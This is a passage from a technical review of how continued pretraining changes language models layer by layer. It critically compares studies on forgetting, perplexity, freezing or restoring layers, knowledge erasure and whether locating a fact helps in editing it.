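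The same experiment provides the best evidence against the overwriting explanation. When the researchers ran the original list of edges with weights from later epochs, it performed best near the end of training. An edge that leaves the top 50,000 can evidently still be useful, as in Ou and colleagues' test of old circuits with new weights. The small LLaMA's average recall also held at 40% from epoch 4, even as its circuits kept drifting from the original.

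The two studies also differ in several ways that could affect how much a circuit changes:

- **The facts.** Ou and colleagues' facts were invented, while Mousavi and colleagues used the heads of state of 16 countries, most of whom LLaMA would already have known. Three of them, for the United States, Poland and Ireland, took office after the stated download date of the training pages, 2 January 2025.
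- **The trained weights.** The LoRA updates changed only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. The MLPs, which probably store much of a model's factual knowledge, stayed frozen. Ordinary continued pretraining changes both, so it can store a fact without rerouting attention as much.
- **The starting model.** Ou and colleagues trained their models on text much like the sentences they later used as prompts. Mousavi and colleagues started from assistants, and some of the early turnover may reflect a return to plain text prediction.

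Mousavi and colleagues ran their extraction five times and got nearly identical results. But they used one sentence template and the same 16 countries each time, so the agreement doesn't show how much the circuits would vary with different prompts.

### A more favourable result with newer web pages

Öncel and colleagues trained six open models on newer web pages and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They tested the models on true/false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. They scored the models by macro-F1, which gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model can't do well just by favouring the most common one.

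Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff, and the average gain across all six was 0.043. Five also improved on older questions, with an average gain of 0.027, though one of those five gains rounds to zero. Llama-3.2-1B, the base version of the model in Mousavi and colleagues' circuit analysis, did not improve on either set.

Öncel and colleagues attribute the improvement on older questions mainly to the old material in their training text, since only about 30–40% of the web addresses in each crawl were new. This helps explain the result, but it can't account for the whole difference between the two studies, because Mousavi and colleagues also trained on new versions of familiar pages. But their corpus was much narrower and contained little that would help the models keep skills such as answering multiple-choice questions.

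Repetition alone doesn't explain it either. Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on 6 billion tokens for seven epochs, and its scores were almost the same as after one. Seven passes over a corpus that size are very different from 100 passes over 100 pages.

The learning rate may matter more. Öncel and colleagues tried between two and nine learning rates per model and reported the best results. Llama-3.2-1B's average score was 0.47 before training, 0.46 after training at a rate of one millionth, and 0.42 at ten millionths. Mousavi and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave lower perplexity, a measure they later criticised. A rate chosen for recall might have produced less forgetting. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, since LoRA usually needs higher rates.

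It's also doubtful that the gains on older questions all come from knowledge. Öncel and colleagues wrote another set of questions from pages published after the training text ended, so the models couldn't have read the answers. Five of six models improved on these too, by an average of 0.028, about the same as on the older questions. The researchers attribute this to knowledge and reasoning better aligned with the present. A simpler possibility is that the models got better at answering this kind of question. If Gemma had recovered many old facts, it should have improved on both types of older questions, but its score rose from 0.53 to 0.63 on true/false questions and slipped from 0.38 to 0.37 on multiple-choice questions.

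Repeated updating seems to cause little forgetting in this setting. After three rounds of training on data from consecutive six-month periods, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.535 on the oldest questions, compared with 0.536 before the first round.

### Counting the answers that change

Across 191 comparisons of individual answers before and after training, Öncel and colleagues found that runs with more newly correct answers also had more newly wrong ones (correlation 0.68). The models lost about six correct answers for every ten they gained. Öncel and colleagues suggest that facts share overlapping directions in the network, so storing one disturbs others. But changed guesses would produce the same pattern, since a guess can change from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

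Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, propose a correction for this. Suppose a test has $k$ options, and the model guesses evenly among them whenever it doesn't know the answer. Its accuracy is $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ after. Wrong guesses are $k-1$ times as common as lucky ones, so lucky guesses make up $(1-a_0)/(k-1)$ of all answers before training. If the model guesses afresh afterwards, the share of answers that go from right to wrong by luck alone is

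$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1)$$

Forgetting is then the observed share minus this amount, or zero if the result is negative.

Applying the formula to Öncel and colleagues' true/false questions greatly lowers the estimate of forgetting. Llama-3.1-8B got about 74% of the older questions right both before and after training, so luck would turn $0.26 \times 0.26$, or about 7%, of answers from right to wrong. The observed share was 8.5%, which leaves less than 2% as forgetting. For OLMo2-1B, the formula predicts that luck would turn about 17% of answers from right to wrong, but only 12.3% changed that way. The correction is too strong in this case, probably because a slightly changed model tends to repeat its old guesses. The true amount of forgetting lies between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

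Harmon and colleagues used this measure to compare Qwen2.5 base models with versions further pretrained on large amounts of code or mathematics. They tested the models on questions from 12 public benchmarks, covering subjects from law to common sense. Forgetting was low to moderate and spread across the subjects, and the domain training rarely improved unrelated abilities. Larger models forgot somewhat less, and the mathematics models forgot more than the code models. For the 7-billion-parameter code model, the usual comparison of average scores showed little forgetting, while the question-by-question count showed a moderate amount.

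These results are closer to domain-adaptive pretraining as companies practise it than those of the other two studies. They also depend heavily on the prompt. With an ordinary chat prompt, the code models appeared to forget a great deal, because they often wrote code and buried the answer in it. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few examples of the expected format. Harmon and colleagues therefore caution that their measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has.

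The models' answers also vary randomly because tokens were sampled instead of always being the most likely ones. An unchanged model might get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, and the correction for guessing doesn't fully account for this. Running the base model twice would show how many answers change without further training.

### What perplexity misses

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, and few of those tokens depend on knowledge of the field. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens, 20 of them technical terms, and a perplexity of 10. If training lowers the loss on each technical term by 2, the average loss falls by 0.04 and perplexity drops only to 9.6. If the loss on each of the other 980 tokens also rises by 0.05, perplexity instead rises slightly to about 10.1, even though the model predicts the technical terms far better. Perplexity can also improve when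 a model learns a field's phrasing and formatting but few of its facts.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the first version of *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) trained Llama-2 on a long sequence of fields and tested it on AI after each one. Ranks on their prompts from AI papers were best after related fields and worst after unrelated ones, while perplexity on AI text showed no such pattern. Among seven versions of GPT-2 XL, the ranks also agreed more closely than perplexity did with a test written by Claude.

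However, perplexity correlated significantly with the Claude-written test when the researchers compared models from different families. It apparently reflects the large differences between GPT-2 and a modern model, but not always the smaller ones between checkpoints. The benchmark's correlation of 0.99 with the textbook prompts doesn't show which measure is better, because the researchers compared perplexity with a different test. They also calculated perplexity on a different collection of text from the one used for the benchmark prompts, which could explain some of the disagreement.

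### How quickly models adapt

Like the attribute rate, GPT-2 XL's benchmark ranks and perplexity had changed substantially by step 500, after at most about 8 million tokens. Sharma and colleagues conclude that small models need little training to adapt to a field, though word frequency could again explain much of this early change.

They saw a similar curve in the original pretraining of OLMo-2, using prompts about physics and society. Ranks improved steeply over roughly the first quarter of the 50 earliest checkpoints, then more slowly. At the fiftieth checkpoint, the ranks were still clearly worse than the finished model's. Öncel and colleagues also found that scores for OLMo2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B changed little after the first third of the run.

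Evenly spaced checkpoints are a poor choice for layer-by-layer studies. If a researcher decodes GPT-2 XL's layers at the start and then every 5,000 steps, much of the adaptation will have happened by the second measurement. Saving checkpoints at steps 50, 100, 200 and 500 as well would show which layers' readouts change first. Asking the model the same questions at each checkpoint would show whether its answers improve at the same time.

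## Freezing, training or restoring chosen layers

A medical term may become much easier to decode at layer 20 after domain-adaptive pretraining, but this doesn't show that the weight changes responsible are in layer 20. The distinction matters for anyone who wants to train only the layers around it to save computation, or to freeze them (exclude their weights from further updates) to limit forgetting. Researchers can test such plans by changing which layers can learn and measuring what the finished model can do. These experiments also test earlier claims. If forgetting starts in the middle layers, protecting those layers should reduce it. Freezing the lower layers should hurt performance if they are the last to store new facts.

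### Choosing which half to train

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, used layer readouts to decide which half of a model to train, and then trained it. Their method, LayerTracer, takes the token that the model finally predicts, right or wrong, and decodes its probability $P(\ell)$ after each layer. It then computes the relative change from the layer before:

$$\mathrm{Ratio}(\ell) = \left|\frac{P(\ell)-P(\ell-1)}{P(\ell)+10^{-6}}\right|$$

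They count every layer with a ratio above zero as part of the region where the model carries out the task. This rule includes nearly every layer, because a probability is almost never exactly the same after two different layers. In practice, they rely on heat maps, which show the highest ratios in the deep layers of three Qwen3 models.

The formula itself contributes to that pattern. A tenfold rise from 0.01 to 0.1 has a ratio of 0.9, but a tenfold rise from a billionth to a hundred-millionth has a ratio of only 0.009, because the added constant is much larger than such small probabilities. The formula also counts falls, and a fall from 0.1 to 0.01 has a ratio of 9.

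LayerTracer also measures sensitivity by setting the hidden states of the prompt's worked examples to zero after one layer and recording how much the final output changes. The size of this effect differed most between neighbouring layers in the lower part of the network, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that lower layers can absorb new knowledge. But zeroing the examples at layer 25 may do little because attention has already copied the relevant information from them. And if the lower layers are easy to disrupt, that could equally be a reason to freeze them.

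The prompts for this diagnosis were short word puzzles, such as giving the opposite of "cold". For the training test, Wu and colleagues continued pretraining the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text. The table shows accuracy on C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of Chinese exam questions, scored both from the model's written answers and from its logits for the answer options.

| Layers trained | C-Eval, written | C-Eval, logits | CMMLU, written | CMMLU, logits |
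|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.6% | 26.3% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Lower half only | 29.4% | 29.6% | 28.3% | 28.4% |
| Upper half only | 25.4% | 25.6% | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Training the lower half scored highest every time, but two of the three models barely beat the roughly 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. C-Eval's validation set has about 1,350 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the 2.8-point lead over full training is not decisive by itself. The similar lead on CMMLU makes luck a less likely explanation.

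Wu and colleagues report a standard deviation of zero over five runs, but these were five evaluations of the same trained model by a deterministic procedure, so the scores could not vary. The paper doesn't give the spread over repeated training runs or the original model's score. If Qwen3-0.6B already scored above 29.4% before this training, every strategy lowered its score, and the best one lowered it least. The sample outputs make this a real possibility. In one that the paper lists among its good cases, the model with the trained lower half was asked to complete a sentence about Beijing being the capital and Shanghai being something else, and it called Shanghai the capital of China after 1949.

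It is also odd that the training loss ended lower when only the lower half was trainable than when every layer was. Full training could leave the upper half unchanged, so it should be able to fit the text at least as well. The shared learning rate probably didn't suit full training, which would make full training a weak baseline.

LayerTracer also gave a much better score to training the lower two-thirds of the layers (0.392) than to training the lower half (0.138), but Wu and colleagues tested only the halfway split.

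### Restoring the old weights

Ahuja and Blevins worked in the opposite direction. They first let every layer change, then moved groups of layers back towards their original weights. For a group $G$,

$$\theta_G(\alpha) = \theta_G^{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\big(\theta_G^{\text{adapted}} - \theta_G^{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $\alpha = 1$ keeps the new weights and $\alpha = 0$ restores the old ones. The rest of the network stays as training left it. Their model was Gemma-3-4B, with 34 layers, after further pretraining on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages. This training had cut its accuracy on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, from 69.9% to 60.2%.

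Restoring the middle group recovered 7.7 points, more than restoring the first or last group. But the middle group had 19 layers, compared with nine in the first and six in the last, so its size alone might explain the larger recovery. Ahuja and Blevins therefore also restored six layers at a time. The translation column uses ChrF, a score out of 100 for how closely the short runs of characters in a translation match those in a reference.

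| Layers restored (counting from 0) | Change in comprehension (points) | Change in translation (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

Restoring layers 10 to 15 alone recovered about three quarters of what restoring the whole middle group had, so the number of layers restored doesn't explain the result. This is good evidence that changes in those layers caused much of the lost comprehension. The table leaves out windows that cover layers 16 to 23, so the damage could extend into higher layers.

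Translation had improved greatly during training, but restoring the last six layers to their old weights worsened translation out of English in all five language families, by 3.6 to 15.8 points. It also worsened translation into English from four of the families, but slightly improved it from the Indic languages. Restoring the first nine layers improved translation into English from Slavic, Germanic and Romance languages but worsened it from Indic and Austronesian ones.

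The knowledge stored in the restored layers can't by itself explain some of these results. Restoring all 19 middle layers slightly improved translation into English in every family, but restoring only layers 10 to 15 worsened it in every family, by up to 11 points. The six-layer test used only two languages per family, which may explain part of the difference. The windows 27–32 and 28–33 share five layers, but restoring one lowered the score by 18.5 points and restoring the other by 8.0. A restored layer has to work with neighbours that adapted to its newer version, and this mismatch can lower scores more than the old weights raise them.

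Ahuja and Blevins then tested whether freezing layers during training works as well as restoring them later. They trained a separate model for each language family with layers 10 to 15 frozen. Average comprehension was 71.1%, compared with 69.6% without freezing and 69.9% for the original model. The gain was small, and the unfrozen family models had hardly forgotten anything, so freezing had little to prevent. The comprehension results cover only this one set of frozen layers, so freezing six other layers might have helped as much.

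Freezing was less successful for translation. With layers 5 to 10 frozen, the average score was 43.1, compared with 44.1 without freezing and 45.2 when the same layers were restored after training. The Austronesian model often produced no translation at all. Restoring layers 27 to 32 had badly hurt the jointly trained model, but it raised the Austronesian model's score from 25.0 to 40.3 and cut its share of empty outputs from 57.5% to 7.0%. Training those late layers seems to have harmed the Austronesian model's output more than it helped.

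### Lower layers during training and afterwards

The idea of concentrating new knowledge in the lower layers predates LayerTracer. In *Llama SLayer 8B*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) removed single layers from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and separately inserted extra ones. Both changes lowered scores on general questions more when made in the first half of the network. They concluded that the lower layers matter most for adding knowledge, so they inserted new layers there and trained mainly those on mathematics and code.

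Their own comparison shows only a small benefit. The original Llama-2-7B averaged 45.3 over seven benchmarks. With eight new layers and 5 billion tokens of training, the average was 45.9 when all the new layers were in the first half of the model, 45.4 when they were in the second half, 45.3 when they were evenly spaced, and 46.1 when they were packed most densely around the middle. Most of these averages barely changed from the original, though mathematics and coding did improve. As with LayerTracer, their argument also relies on the assumption that a layer the network can't do without is a good layer to train.

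Stronger evidence for the lower layers comes from biomedical encoders, which are masked-word models like BERT. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted a 22-layer French encoder by switching it to next-token prediction and then back to masked-word prediction. This detour raised its average F1 score on eight biomedical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. They then repeated the detour with some layers frozen. In a separate test on one diagnosis task, they copied groups of layers from the finished detour model into the model trained only on masked words.

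| Layers | Average F1 when frozen during the detour | Share of the detour's gain recovered by copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 59.3 | −12% |
| 8–14 | 61.2 | 35% |
| 15–21 | Not tested | −6% |

Freezing the lower layers removed most of the gain, while freezing the middle layers removed little. These averages come from nine fine-tuning runs per task, so they are more reliable than most results in this area. Copying the trained lower layers into the other model made it worse, and only copying the middle layers helped. So most of the gain depended on changes in the lower layers, but those layers didn't hold it in a form the other model could use. One explanation is that these changes altered the input to the middle layers during training, and so affected what the middle layers learned.

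Touchent and de la Clergerie don't report what happens when the lower layers stay frozen during ordinary masked-word training, which would be a useful control. If freezing them there also lowers the score by about two points, the lower layers matter for biomedical adaptation in general and not just for the detour. The copying test used one task and three random seeds, so the 35% is only a rough figure.

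### Erasing knowledge at one layer

Erasing a topic is roughly the reverse of domain adaptation and gives another way to compare layers. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on chemistry, history and law questions in seven languages, then tried to remove only the chemistry. Their main method changes one layer's weights so that its hidden states for chemistry questions move towards a fixed random vector, while its states for other questions stay close to the original. The erasure training used English, Spanish and Portuguese, so the results in German show whether the effects spread to other languages.

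| Layer edited (of 32) | Chemistry, English | History and law, English | History and law, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 84% | 58% |
| 2 | 2% | 63% | 1% |
| 9 | 2% | 77% | 49% |
| 16 | 0% | 79% | 56% |
| 30 | 86% | 84% | 58% |

Edits at layers 9 and 16 removed the chemistry answers with modest side effects. The edit at layer 2 also damaged other subjects, and the edit at layer 30 did nothing. The chemistry score of 2% is far below the 25% expected by chance on four-option questions, which suggests that the edited model had stopped giving usable answers about chemistry rather than just losing the facts.

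Li and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether they had removed the knowledge or only suppressed it at the output. The value of this check depends on which layer they read. Their appendix lists layers 9 and 32, but they don't state which of the two the results table shows. It can't be layer 9, because editing layer 16 cut the readout for English chemistry from 29.4% to 2.4%, and an edit at layer 16 can't change the hidden state after layer 9. The edit at layer 30 also shifted most of the values by a few hundredths of a point, which suggests that the readout comes from a layer near the top.

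The table therefore most likely shows layer 32, the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own output. A low value there could mean either that the chemistry knowledge was removed or that it was suppressed. When layer 9 is the edited layer, reading it wouldn't show which happened either, because the method deliberately scrambles the hidden state there. Training a classifier on the later hidden states, or measuring how quickly the model relearns the chemistry, would be more informative.

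The readout also tracked knowledge poorly before any erasure. Fine-tuning raised English chemistry accuracy from 12% to 86%, but the readout rose only from 23% to 29%.

The best layer varied with the method and the model. Another erasure method, SimNPO, removed chemistry knowledge at a shallow layer while keeping average accuracy on the other subjects at 55%, close to the 59% before erasure. In Qwen2.5-7B, similar hidden states were a poor guide to the best layer to edit. Li and colleagues chose layer 19 because texts with the same meaning had similar hidden states there across languages, but editing it left average chemistry accuracy at 16%. Editing layer 12, outside their recommended range, left it below 2%, and accuracy on the other subjects was only about 1.6 points lower.

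### Shallow, middle and deep

These studies call different parts of the network "shallow" and "middle", so it helps to convert their results to a percentage of depth.

| Study | Result | Position in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Best half to train | 0–50% |
| Chen and colleagues | Better half for new layers, by a small margin | 0–50% |
| Touchent and de la Clergerie | Layers that must be free to change | 0–36% |
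| Ahuja and Blevins | Best layers to restore for comprehension | 29–47% |
| Ahuja and Blevins | Best layers to restore for translation | 15–32% |
| Li and colleagues | Best layers to edit in Llama | 28–50% |

Most of the important changes, good and bad, happened in the lower half of the layers. But the practical advice conflicts, because the layers that Ahuja and Blevins would protect are all in the half that Wu and colleagues would train. Both could be right about their own models, since they used different text, training settings and tests. Layers that learn new material well may also be the ones where it does the most damage to old skills.

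Training or editing only the upper layers worked poorly in several of these experiments. Training only the upper half of Qwen3-0.6B left it near chance, and editing layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no effect. Translation is the exception, since restoring the old upper layers usually undid much of the improvement. The upper layers are closest to where the model chooses output tokens, so a field with unusual notation, such as chemistry, might need more change there than one written in ordinary prose.

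### Why the best layer to change can be somewhere else

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact helps with changing it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and located each one by causal tracing, the same add-noise-and-restore test that Choe and colleagues used, here restoring the MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

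$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In one of their examples, noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" as the Space Needle's city from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. They then applied ROME at nine layers. ROME rewrites the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

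A layer's tracing effect was a poor guide to how well edits worked there, although edits should work best at layers with a large effect if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

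The contrast is a little less striking than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the variation was therefore between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

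Their explanation relies on the residual stream. Suppose layer 12 makes "Rome" lead "Paris" by 3 logits. An edit at layer 5 or layer 20 that adds 4 logits to "Paris" reverses the order, even though layer 12 still holds the old fact. Edits at many layers can therefore override a fact, whichever layer stores it. Training can likewise change the model's output through layers other than the one a readout highlights.

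*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), a reply, accepts part of this but argues that the method of locating a fact matters. It compares editing the components that first supply a fact with editing those that turn it into an answer. Methods that look for a strong direct effect on the output tend to find the components that produce the answer. Editing those was less robust because the underlying knowledge remained in the model. Editing the components that supply the fact kept it out of the residual stream in any format.

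The two results are compatible. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer, and overriding a fact is enough to do that. The reply measured whether the change held up, which depends more on the source of the fact. For domain-adaptive pretraining, this is a reason for particular caution with the logit lens. It shows where a word becomes readable as an output, so it is more likely to point to the layers that express a fact than to those that supply it.

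Both studies edited existing facts, whereas domain-adaptive pretraining adds thousands of new ones at once, so the best layers to train can't be determined from either study. A direct test would train groups of layers at several depths, including the group selected using a readout. Each group would have the same number of layers, its own tuned learning rate and several training runs. The readout would be useful for choosing layers only if its group reliably did better than the others.
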